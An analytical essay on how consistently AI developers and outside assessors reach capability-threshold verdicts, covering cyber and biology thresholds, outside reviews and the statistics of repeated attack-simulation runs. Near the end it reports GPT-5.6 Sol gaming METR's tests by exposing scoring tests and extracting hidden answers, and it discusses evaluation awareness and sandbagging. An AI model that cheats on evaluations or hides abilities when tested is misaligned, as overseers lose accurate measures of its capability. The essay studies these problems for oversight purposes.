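METR and Anthropic's disagreement over the AI research threshold is unusual because both gave views on the same models and threshold. Usually only the developer publishes a verdict on its models. Readers can check whether verdicts are consistent by comparing different companies' verdicts on models of similar ability, although no two models are equal. They can also compare a developer's verdict with a later one from an outside assessor, although such assessors often have little to go on except the developer's own account.

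### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues use the two cyber releases of April 2026 to argue for a common minimum standard. Because OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, it added safeguards, launched a Trusted Access programme and published a system card comparing the model's scores with criteria it had set beforehand. Anthropic's Mythos Preview triggered no requirements under the company's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Yet when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model, it solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" problems, which are security puzzles with a hidden text to retrieve. Mythos Preview also found, unaided, a software flaw now listed in the American government's vulnerability database.

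Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. They conclude that the two companies responded differently to the same underlying capability because only one had a formal threshold. Under their proposed floor, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

"The same underlying capability" is roughly right, as there is little evidence that Mythos Preview was much stronger than GPT-5.5. Both models completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, and the institute at first reported three completed runs for Mythos Preview, not six. Even six completed runs against GPT-5.5's two could be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The safest reading is that Mythos Preview was at least as capable as GPT-5.5. If so, a difference in ability cannot explain why only GPT-5.5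 received a verdict.

The case is limited evidence about consistency, because only OpenAI applied a threshold. Anthropic had no matching category, so it never decided that Mythos Preview fell short of a threshold. Better tests would not have fixed that gap.

GPT-5.5's two completed runs are also probably not why OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI says it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex, which it released that month, completed the simulated attack in none of ten runs. Even before that, OpenAI had written that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High. GPT-5.5 would probably have received the same safeguards even if it had failed every run. Anterola and colleagues call the episode "a functioning threshold commitment". The commitment did function, but perhaps more as a standing rule for new models than as a response to GPT-5.5's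 test results.

A defender of Anthropic can reply that the company restricted Mythos Preview's release anyway, so its action did not depend on having a category. The blogger thezvi (2026) makes the point more generally in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expecting a leading developer to act as if a model had crossed a threshold whenever the model is obviously risky in the way the threshold was meant to measure. But thezvi also expects developers to reword or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and would prefer them to honour it even then, "because that is what commitments are for".

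The reply is a good answer to the objection that the missing threshold left Mythos Preview without protection, but it is less useful to people outside the company. A restriction that rests on the developer's judgement has no published condition for starting or ending it, so nobody can tell whether the next model should get the same treatment, or point to a broken promise if it does not. And if thezvi is right about how developers behave, a regulator who attaches duties to the verdict is relying on the wrong signal, because the developer's private view of the danger better predicts what the developer will do.

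### What "treated as High" tells the person who receives it

All three large companies have thresholds for biology, and Anterola and colleagues have collected the companies' verdicts on them. The table shows the verdicts on the lower threshold.

| Model | Developer and date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | crossed, provisionally and as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | "treated" as High, without "definitive evidence" |
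| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind, November 2025 | not reached |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | precautionary verdict maintained |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, April 2026 | treated as High |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to have found that its model gives novices significant help, so they disagree with Google DeepMind less than they first appear to. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports many tests, including trials of how much the model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon, attempts by experts to draw dangerous advice from it, virology questions, and a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its threshold described, so it released the model under ASL-3, the third of its numbered sets of safeguards.

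A precautionary verdict means that the developer could not show that the model is below the threshold. Suppose a developer clears a model only if the chance that it has crossed is under 5 per cent, and announces a definite crossing only if the chance is over 90 per cent. "Treated as High" then covers everything in between. Someone who sees only the label cannot tell whether the developer thinks a crossing is unlikely or nearly certain, or how good the tests were. A developer that had run no tests could not rule out a crossing either, so the label may reflect ignorance as much as danger. DeepMind's "not reached" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that the company had ruled out a crossing or only that it thought one improbable.

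The label also stays the same while the models improve. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, kept it for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and was still using it for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Some of these models may be doubtful cases and others far past the threshold, but Anthropic has little reason to find out which, since it already applies the safeguards. A regulator therefore can't use the label to tell how fast the danger has grown since May 2025.

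The phrase does at least appear to mean that the safeguards are on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes an exception. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes. A software setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

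The gap probably did no harm. A model Anthropic used to search the old conversations flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, for eleven months Anthropic told the public that it was treating its models as dangerous, unaware that it was not doing so on one large access route.

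### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's verdict on Astra shows that a precautionary verdict can be temporary. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, with a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts. In response, it introduced isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning during training and testing as well as in ordinary use.

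According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had "preliminary evidence" by 18 August that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September it announced that Astra did. OpenAI's wording in August first described the limits of its tests and then evidence for a crossing, while the September announcement made a claim about the model itself. OpenAI attributes the change to further evidence and additional tests, although a reader who saw only the three headlines might think that Astra had become more dangerous each time.

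One piece of that evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's earlier model Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one chain of attacks that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

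This is alarming, but it does not settle whether Astra met the threshold as written. OpenAI's summary of its verdict matches the first of the threshold's two conditions, which covers attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, at every level of severity and without human intervention. The targets OpenAI described are very widely used, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many", and "expert-led" does not specify how much the experts steered. A strict assessor who had only the announcement could reasonably have concluded only "cannot rule out". OpenAI wrote that it based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole, which is sensible but makes it harder to predict what another assessor would decide.

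The doubt about Astra lasted 25 days, while the doubt about Anthropic's models and CB-1 has lasted more than a year. The main reason is probably that cyber ability is much easier to test. An expert can ask a model to break into a real browser on an isolated computer and see whether it succeeds. No responsible tester can ask a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, so biological verdicts depend on exam questions, harmless substitutes and expert opinion, all of which leave room for doubt. "Cannot rule out" therefore means different things in the two fields, because in cybersecurity the company may know within weeks, while in biology the doubt can be permanent.

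The final verdict that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold also changed less than a reader of OpenAI's framework might expect. Most of the tightening inside the company came in August, while the verdict was still in doubt. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the crossing. In the announcement, it said Astra's safeguards were already sufficient for release, with the model's most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group at first.

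### How much the models themselves confuse the picture

Verdicts from different companies are hard to compare because the models' capabilities, the thresholds and the evidence required can all differ at once. Gemini 3 Pro may have received a milder biological verdict than GPT-5 because it was less capable in biology. Or DeepMind's threshold may be harder to reach, since it depends on expected harm. DeepMind may also have required stronger evidence before concluding that a model had crossed its threshold.

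The companies also used different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of the biological tests Anthropic reported, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of DeepMind's. Question sets give results that outsiders can compare, but they measure knowledge better than they measure practical help. A company that relies on question sets and one that relies on expert trials could reach different verdicts on the same model.

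Three verdicts on three different models are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Agreement would not have been much more informative, because companies that all treat their models as dangerous by default will agree however much the models differ. The April cyber case is easier to interpret only because the model that received no verdict was at least as capable as the one that did, and because Anthropic's policy made the reason clear. To test whether assessors apply a threshold consistently, different assessors have to judge the same model.

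### A second look at Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 a small group of outside reviewers reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for replacing a world-leading specialist in work on novel weapons. They agreed that a crossing was unlikely. But they had only Anthropic's published evidence, and they thought it would be too shallow for more powerful models.

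Their main complaint was that the verdict depended on the judgement of very few people. Anthropic relied mostly on experts who had tried to get strategic advice and original ideas from the model and found it inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If one chemist in four would conclude, after working with a model, that it could do a leading specialist's job, there is a 42 per cent chance that none of three chemists would reach that conclusion. With ten chemists, the chance is under 6 per cent.

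The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved modelling and designing sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, had not drawn out the model's full ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices. The reviewers put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, so the human's time would cost $300 to $750. Even allowing for the processor, they estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard tasks when they can produce more text, and scores on this test still had room to rise.

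This criticism is in tension with the reviewers' agreement. If Anthropic gave the model too little effort, its low score is weak evidence that the model cannot do the work. The reviewers could still agree because the expert trials supported the same conclusion, but those trials had too few experts. Their verdict is best read as finding no reason to think that Anthropic is wrong, which is useful but weaker than a check confirming that the model is below the threshold.

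The reviewers had also used Anthropic's definition of the threshold, as any fair reviewer would. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report acknowledged that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers while falling short of the reworded CB-2. Reviewers who applied the April wording to the same evidence might have reached the opposite verdict. This kind of outside check tests only whether a developer has applied its threshold correctly, so it cannot detect that the developer has moved the threshold to a convenient place.

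### Agreeing with the verdict and rejecting the argument

METR has done more of this work than anyone else, and with better access. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotaging important work on their own initiative. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without the passages it planned to hide from the public. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it published one review of Anthropic's original text and another of a revised version. This is good practice because readers can see what the outside assessors thought before the developer had a chance to repair its case.

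The most instructive of these reviews is METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was very weak evidence because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. METR had found in earlier research that people's answers to such questions tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the survey.

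METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic focused on the point at which AI could take over research completely, but AI might greatly speed up research before then, which could also be dangerous. METR said it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely on the report alone.

METR still agreed with the conclusion. Since Claude Opus 4.6's release, METR had run its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR's reviewers still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, according to the updated version of their *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

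METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk but disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown it. In November, they also agreed about the risk but disagreed about whether the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A record of only whether the outside reviewer endorsed the developer's conclusion would show "yes" both times and omit both disagreements.

In the May review, METR agreed with Anthropic partly because nothing dramatic had happened in the three months since Claude Opus 4.6's release. That is real evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model. METR's agreement makes it more likely that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but it does little to show that Anthropic's method would give the right answer about a more dangerous model. Releasing such a model and waiting three months to see what happened would be unwise.

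### What an independent verdict would add

An outsider's agreement with a developer's verdict is stronger evidence if the outsider would probably have noticed a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten of a developer's "not crossed" verdicts is wrong. A reviewer who reads only the developer's report agrees with 95 per cent of the correct verdicts and 85 per cent of the wrong ones, because most mistakes lie in tests that the report describes too briefly to check. When this reviewer agrees, the chance that the verdict is wrong falls from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent. An assessor who runs separate tests might agree with the same share of correct verdicts but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and this assessor's agreement would lower the chance to about 3 per cent.

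The September review of Mythos 5.1 was close to a review based only on reading. METR's May review was closer to one based on testing, since METR drew on its own evaluations. But in both cases the outside reviewers knew the developer's answer before they started, which tends to bias people toward reaching the same answer.

METR went further in a different type of study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to private information, and it had more editorial independence than in its previous work with developers. In this type of study, the assessor makes its own case about the risk instead of grading the company's. It also applies the same standards to all four companies, which removes a source of confusion that affected the comparisons above. However, the report covers the risk from developers' internal use of AI, not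 their verdicts on weapons or cyberattacks.

For biology, the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a recent Anthropic risk report. They wanted an assessor to see all the private data behind a verdict, ask the company follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. They found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had apparently not arranged anything similar for Mythos 5.1's weapons verdict, although it had let outsiders examine an early version of the model for other dangers, such as acting without human control.

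Even an assessor with full access may miss some of the same things the developer misses. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the three question sets that Epoch AI found most often in companies' biological evaluations. When SecureBio agrees with a developer, that could be partly because both relied on the same test.

### Who can demand a review

Developers invited most of these reviews, but Anthropic has begun to write outside review into its rules. In version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions on choosing reviewers, their timing and access, and the contents of a review.

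The trust had not used its new power when Anthropic published the August report, and thezvi thought it should do so next time at the latest. METR later reviewed the part on automated research. The power is better than none, since a developer that dislikes its reviewers can no longer simply pick others. But a company's own trust may choose not to use it, so the verdict that most needs checking may still go unchecked.

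Anthropic also tried using its own model Mythos 5 as a reviewer, with excellent access but almost no independence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft of the August report for misrepresentations and omissions. The review, which took 24 minutes to produce, described the section it covered as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for completely hiding an informative incident when it could have published an outline. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and printed them. They are useful leads for a human reviewer, but a favourable opinion of Anthropic's models from one of those models can hardly count as a second verdict.

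In the August report, Anthropic also revised its own verdict on old models. It raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low after discovering that its filters had been off on the contractors' platforms. The February report "did not consider" those platforms, so an outsider who checked every argument in it would not have found the mistake.

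## Whether repeated capability tests give the same answer

Most of the outside reviewers described so far judged evidence that a developer had put together. A stricter check is to run the test again. If two competent teams test the same model and only one finds that it crosses a threshold, the verdict depends on who did the testing.

The best public data on whether repeated capability tests give the same answer comes from a simulated attack on a company's network, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built and has run on many models. Anterola and colleagues used its scores to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, and they propose basing a shared cyber threshold on this test.

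### The 32-step attack

AISI calls the simulation "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four parts of a network, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, explores it, and has to use each break-in to make the next one possible until it controls the whole network. The weaknesses are ordinary, such as unpatched software, bad configuration and reused passwords.

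The simulation leaves out most of what would make a real attack difficult. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. A completed run is weak evidence about whether a model could attack the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's High threshold.

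The table combines results from AISI, Anterola and colleagues, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, CAISI. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use in one run.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Runs with 100 million tokens | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | none (10 million only) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
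| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | not stated | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 10 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 10 | 1 |

Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.5 as failing 15 runs out of 15 and GPT-5.3 Codex as failing 10 out of 10, and put the success rate of both below 5 per cent. But according to the notes to AISI's April chart, each model had only five runs beyond 10 million tokens, and no model has finished the simulation with 10 million or fewer. The shorter runs had practically no chance of success, so they are almost no evidence of the success rate at 100 million tokens. The five longer runs are too few to support a figure below 5 per cent, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all five 59 per cent of the time.

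Anterola and colleagues argue that the first completions in 2026 marked a real change in what models can do. They are probably right, but the better evidence is that the average rose from 11 steps to 22. The average uses every run, including the failures, while a count of completions treats a model that stalls at step 5 the same as one that stalls at step 31. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average, yet only Kimi K3 has finished. A high average doesn't mean an attack would succeed, though, because an attacker who always gets stuck at step 25 never takes over the network.

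### How much text the model may use

Anterola and colleagues cite a study in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent. They describe this as a gain in the success rate, but it must be a gain in the number of steps completed, because no model had finished the simulation when the study came out. They also report that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

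The token budget can determine how many full completions a test records. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested finished the simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens. Two teams could therefore both describe their method as "ten runs of The Last Ones" and get different results for Mythos Preview. A team that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would presumably have recorded no full completions, while a team that allowed 100 million would have recorded three or six.

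AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. On its shorter cyber exercises, AISI estimated that the strongest models complete 80 per cent of tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 80 per cent of tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. AI also seemed to be improving faster at the higher budget, where the trend for models of the past year was about 60 per cent steeper.

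AISI sometimes keeps the cap low because the newest models otherwise succeed so often on the shorter exercises that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. It also needs a constant setting to compare this year's models with last year's. The resulting time horizons are adequate for tracking a trend, but they are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular both concluded that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

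Extra tokens do not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see if it succeeds. Budgets may therefore matter less for biological question sets than for tests of cyberattacks or AI research.

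Anterola and colleagues would write a budget of 100 million tokens into the threshold. This would remove one source of disagreement between teams, but the number will become outdated. AISI put the price of a single run of that size at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models. As tokens get cheaper, attackers will be able to buy far more than 100 million, and newer models also make better use of the extra tokens. Two teams could keep agreeing that a model scores zero at the official budget long after it had begun to succeed at larger budgets that criminals can afford. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of performance against budget, which is less convenient for a threshold but would let a regulator see whether the model was still improving when the test stopped.

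### Why the same model has several scores

Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed three out of ten runs in April and six out of ten in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* attributes the change to a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) that the institute had received, and reports stronger cyber results from it.

Luck could explain the difference on this simulation alone. Given nine successes in twenty runs between them, two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about 37 per cent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulation, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in three out of ten attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. Together, the results suggest a real improvement.

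The name "Mythos Preview" covered two versions with different scores, so a verdict about one may not apply to the other. A test run in April, for example, does not necessarily describe the version that customers use in June. AISI warns that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model.

GPT-5.5's scores are harder to explain. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that AISI had seen one completion in ten attempts. On 30 April AISI announced two in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's May post gives three in ten. Anterola and colleagues use two but cite OpenAI's card, which gives one.

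AISI's May post explains the new figure for Mythos Preview but not the one for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure may come from a different checkpoint. OpenAI had supplied two, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests, and its card doesn't specify which of them completed the simulation. The figure may also come from a different variant, since The Decoder, a technology news site, labels the curve in AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", although AISI's text calls the model GPT-5.5. Or AISI may have run new batches or rescored old runs.

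Chance alone could explain the difference. If GPT-5.5 succeeds in one run out of five on average, the chance of exactly one success in ten runs is 27 per cent, of exactly two 30 per cent, and of exactly three 20 per cent. All three published figures are what one would expect from testing the same model three times. A reader cannot tell random variation from a change of model without knowing the checkpoint, the settings and the number of fresh runs behind each figure.

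### A lower bound that does no work

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards when its rate of full completion is distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per run, a fixed harness and a number of runs chosen in advance. Because small batches are noisy, they use the lower end of the rate's Clopper-Pearson interval instead of the raw rate, so that a single noisy draw doesn't decide the result. A model crosses the threshold if that lower end is above zero. The interval is a standard range of true success rates that are compatible with the observed results. For two successes in ten runs, it extends from about 3 to 56 per cent.

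Unfortunately, one success always puts it above zero. Take a batch of n runs with a single success. At the usual 95 per cent level, the lower bound L is the success rate at which the chance of seeing at least one success would be only 2.5 per cent:

1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025, so L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

If exactly one run succeeds, the lower bound L is 0.25 per cent with ten runs and 0.0025 per cent with a thousand. L stays above zero however many runs there are, because a model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed. If no run succeeds, L is exactly zero. Under this rule, a model therefore crosses the threshold if any run succeeds, so a single run can decide the verdict, which is what Anterola and colleagues wanted to prevent.

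To see what follows, take a model that truly succeeds in 10 per cent of runs, and let two teams run it ten times each. The chance that a team sees at least one success is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so each team declares a crossing 65 per cent of the time and sees nothing 35 per cent of the time. They reach opposite verdicts when one sees a success and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways:

2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.45

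Two teams that run the test correctly, with the same model, software and budget, would disagree about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

Kimi K3 may be such a model. It completed the simulation once in ten attempts, so it has crossed the threshold under the proposed rule. The confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.25 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, a second team running another ten attempts would have about a one in three chance of reporting that the model had not crossed the threshold.

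The two teams disagree about this model 21 per cent of the time with 20 runs each, and only 1 per cent of the time with 50. But more runs also make them more likely to disagree about weaker models. The next table gives the chance that two teams reach opposite verdicts under four rules, for models with different true success rates. The last two rules require the Clopper-Pearson lower bound to exceed 5 per cent instead of zero, which takes at least three successes in 10 runs or eleven in 100.

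| The model crosses if it has | True rate 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 success in 10 runs | 17% | 48% | 45% | 19% | 5% |
| at least 1 success in 100 runs | 46% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| at least 3 successes in 10 runs | under 1% | 2% | 13% | 44% | 47% |
| at least 11 successes in 100 runs | under 1% | 2% | 49% | 1% | under 1% |

Under the rule that any success counts, the threshold gets stricter as the number of runs increases. Teams that do 10 runs each will disagree most about models that succeed about 7 per cent of the time. With 100 runs each, that figure falls to about 0.7 per cent. A regulator who did 100 runs would in effect be using a threshold ten times stricter than a developer who did 10, even though both would be citing the same wording. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of runs in advance but don't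 propose a number.

Raising the threshold without adding runs mostly changes which models the teams disagree about. With a threshold of three successes in ten, they would seldom disagree about a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, but would disagree close to half the time about one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5, for example, would have crossed this threshold on AISI's figure from May, but not on either of the earlier figures.

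Doing both works better. With 100 runs and a line of eleven successes, teams still disagree about a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but they almost always agree about models that succeed 5 or 20 per cent of the time. Wherever the line is set, some models will be too close to it for teams to agree reliably, and more runs can only reduce their number. The calculation is a best case because it assumes that the runs are independent and that both teams have the same checkpoint and tools.

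One defence of the simple rule is that it can miss a capability but can't find one that isn't there. A real success shows that the model can do the task, while ten failures show very little, so when two teams disagree, the team that saw a success is right. The teams should therefore pool their runs. Two teams that pooled their 20 runs of the 10 per cent model would see at least one success 88 per cent of the time, and they would share one verdict.

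The rule cannot show that a model is safe. If a model fails all ten runs, the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is still 31 per cent, so "not crossed" would only mean "not seen to cross in ten tries". To bring the upper end below 5 per cent, a team would need 72 failures in a row. A better rule would allow three answers: crossed if the whole interval lies above the line, not crossed if it all lies below, and undecided otherwise. Testers would then add runs only in the undecided cases. AISI has released a tool called optstop that works on a similar principle, continuing a test until the estimate is precise enough.

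At $85 each, 72 runs of Opus 4.6 would cost about $6,100, so money is a minor obstacle to repeating the tests. Time before a release and secure computers for running attacks may be scarcer.

### Scoring and software

Two teams can get different results from identical recordings of a test if they score them differently. The clearest example is METR (2026) on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

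| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure (METR's normal method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest of the three figures is more than 20 times the lowest. If a regulator had set a threshold at 40 hours, about one working week, the model would have been under it by METR's normal method and over it by the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

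METR reasonably records a failure when a model steals the answer, because the model has not shown that it can write the program. But the model may have been able to write it and taken the quicker way, in which case a failure understates its ability. Discarding the attempt avoids both overstating and understating that ability, but it loses data, and it left METR with none for several of the long tasks that matter most.

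Deciding how to score cheating is harder still in cybersecurity, because getting at hidden files is part of the skill the threshold covers. Cheating that should count against a model in a programming test could be evidence that it can hack. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so anyone who adopts a rule under which one success is enough will need to define success. METR adds that the instructions given to a model, and even the exact wording of a task, can affect how often the model cheats. Two teams may therefore record different amounts of cheating even if they score it the same way.

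Results also depend on whether testers count a model's first attempt or its best of several. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's results on expert-level security exercises both ways. GPT-5.5 solved 67 per cent of them with one attempt at each, the second-highest score of any model, and 90 per cent when one success in five attempts was enough, the highest score. The margins of error are wide, at 16 and 13 points respectively. The first figure is more relevant to a job where a failed attempt gives the attacker away, and the second to breaking a program that the attacker has copied to a private computer.

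The choice of harness can also change the result. AISI uses a simple one for its shorter cyber exercises so that results are comparable between models, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models could do with a stronger one. In an invented example, a model solves 60 per cent of a set of exercises with a plain harness used for every company's models, and 90 per cent with one its developer built for it. The first figure is fairer for comparing models, but the second is probably more relevant to a dangerous capability, since a determined attacker will use the best software available. If the threshold were 75 per cent and didn't specify a harness, two teams could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

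These tests also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave unusually well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found at least moderate signs of this awareness in GPT-5.5's written reasoning in 22 per cent of samples, up from 12 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. In one test, where a high score would have had unwelcome consequences for the model, the figure was 52 per cent, compared with zero when that incentive was absent. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6 per cent and didn't sandbag, but it explicitly identified the exercise as a sandbagging test in some of its reasoning, so its good behaviour is hard to interpret. Models can also work out specific details about who is testing them. When AISI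 placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. These results are a reason for doubt, but none of them shows that awareness changed a capability score. If it ever does, two teams could get different scores because one team's test was easier to recognise.

### Several institutes testing one model

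GPT-5.5 is one of the few models with cyber results from three outside bodies published in one place, OpenAI's system card. AISI found that the model could complete the network attack, which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex had not done. Irregular measured an average success rate of 26 per cent on a set of long attack scenarios, up from 9 per cent for GPT-5.4. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on security puzzles and at finding flaws, but its experts saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3 Codex when they tried the model themselves.

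All three bodies found progress, but the CAISI experts' impressions alone gave little reason to think that GPT-5.5 needed new safeguards. Only Irregular's finding is close to the wording of a threshold. It thought the model might remove some existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which is nearly OpenAI's definition of High. The three bodies used different exercises, so their results cannot show whether they would have agreed on the same question.

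Governments have also tested models together. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Kimi K3 in July 2026. A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran a joint exercise on AI agents, which AISI reported in July 2025. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and was meant to improve methods for testing agents. The network has since worked on common practice for evaluations, most recently in Seoul in July 2026.

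Work of this kind should bring the institutes' budgets, harnesses and scoring closer together, which would remove the largest differences described above. It does not measure how often the institutes disagree. To measure that, each institute would have to test the same checkpoint separately and commit to a verdict before seeing the others'. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 jointly and found it well behind the leading American models, which averaged 28.5 steps. NIST gives a single count of completions, one in ten. If that is the model's true rate, two institutes that each did ten separate runs under the proposed rule would have had a nearly even chance of reaching different verdicts.

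## What trials with human participants say about "significant help"

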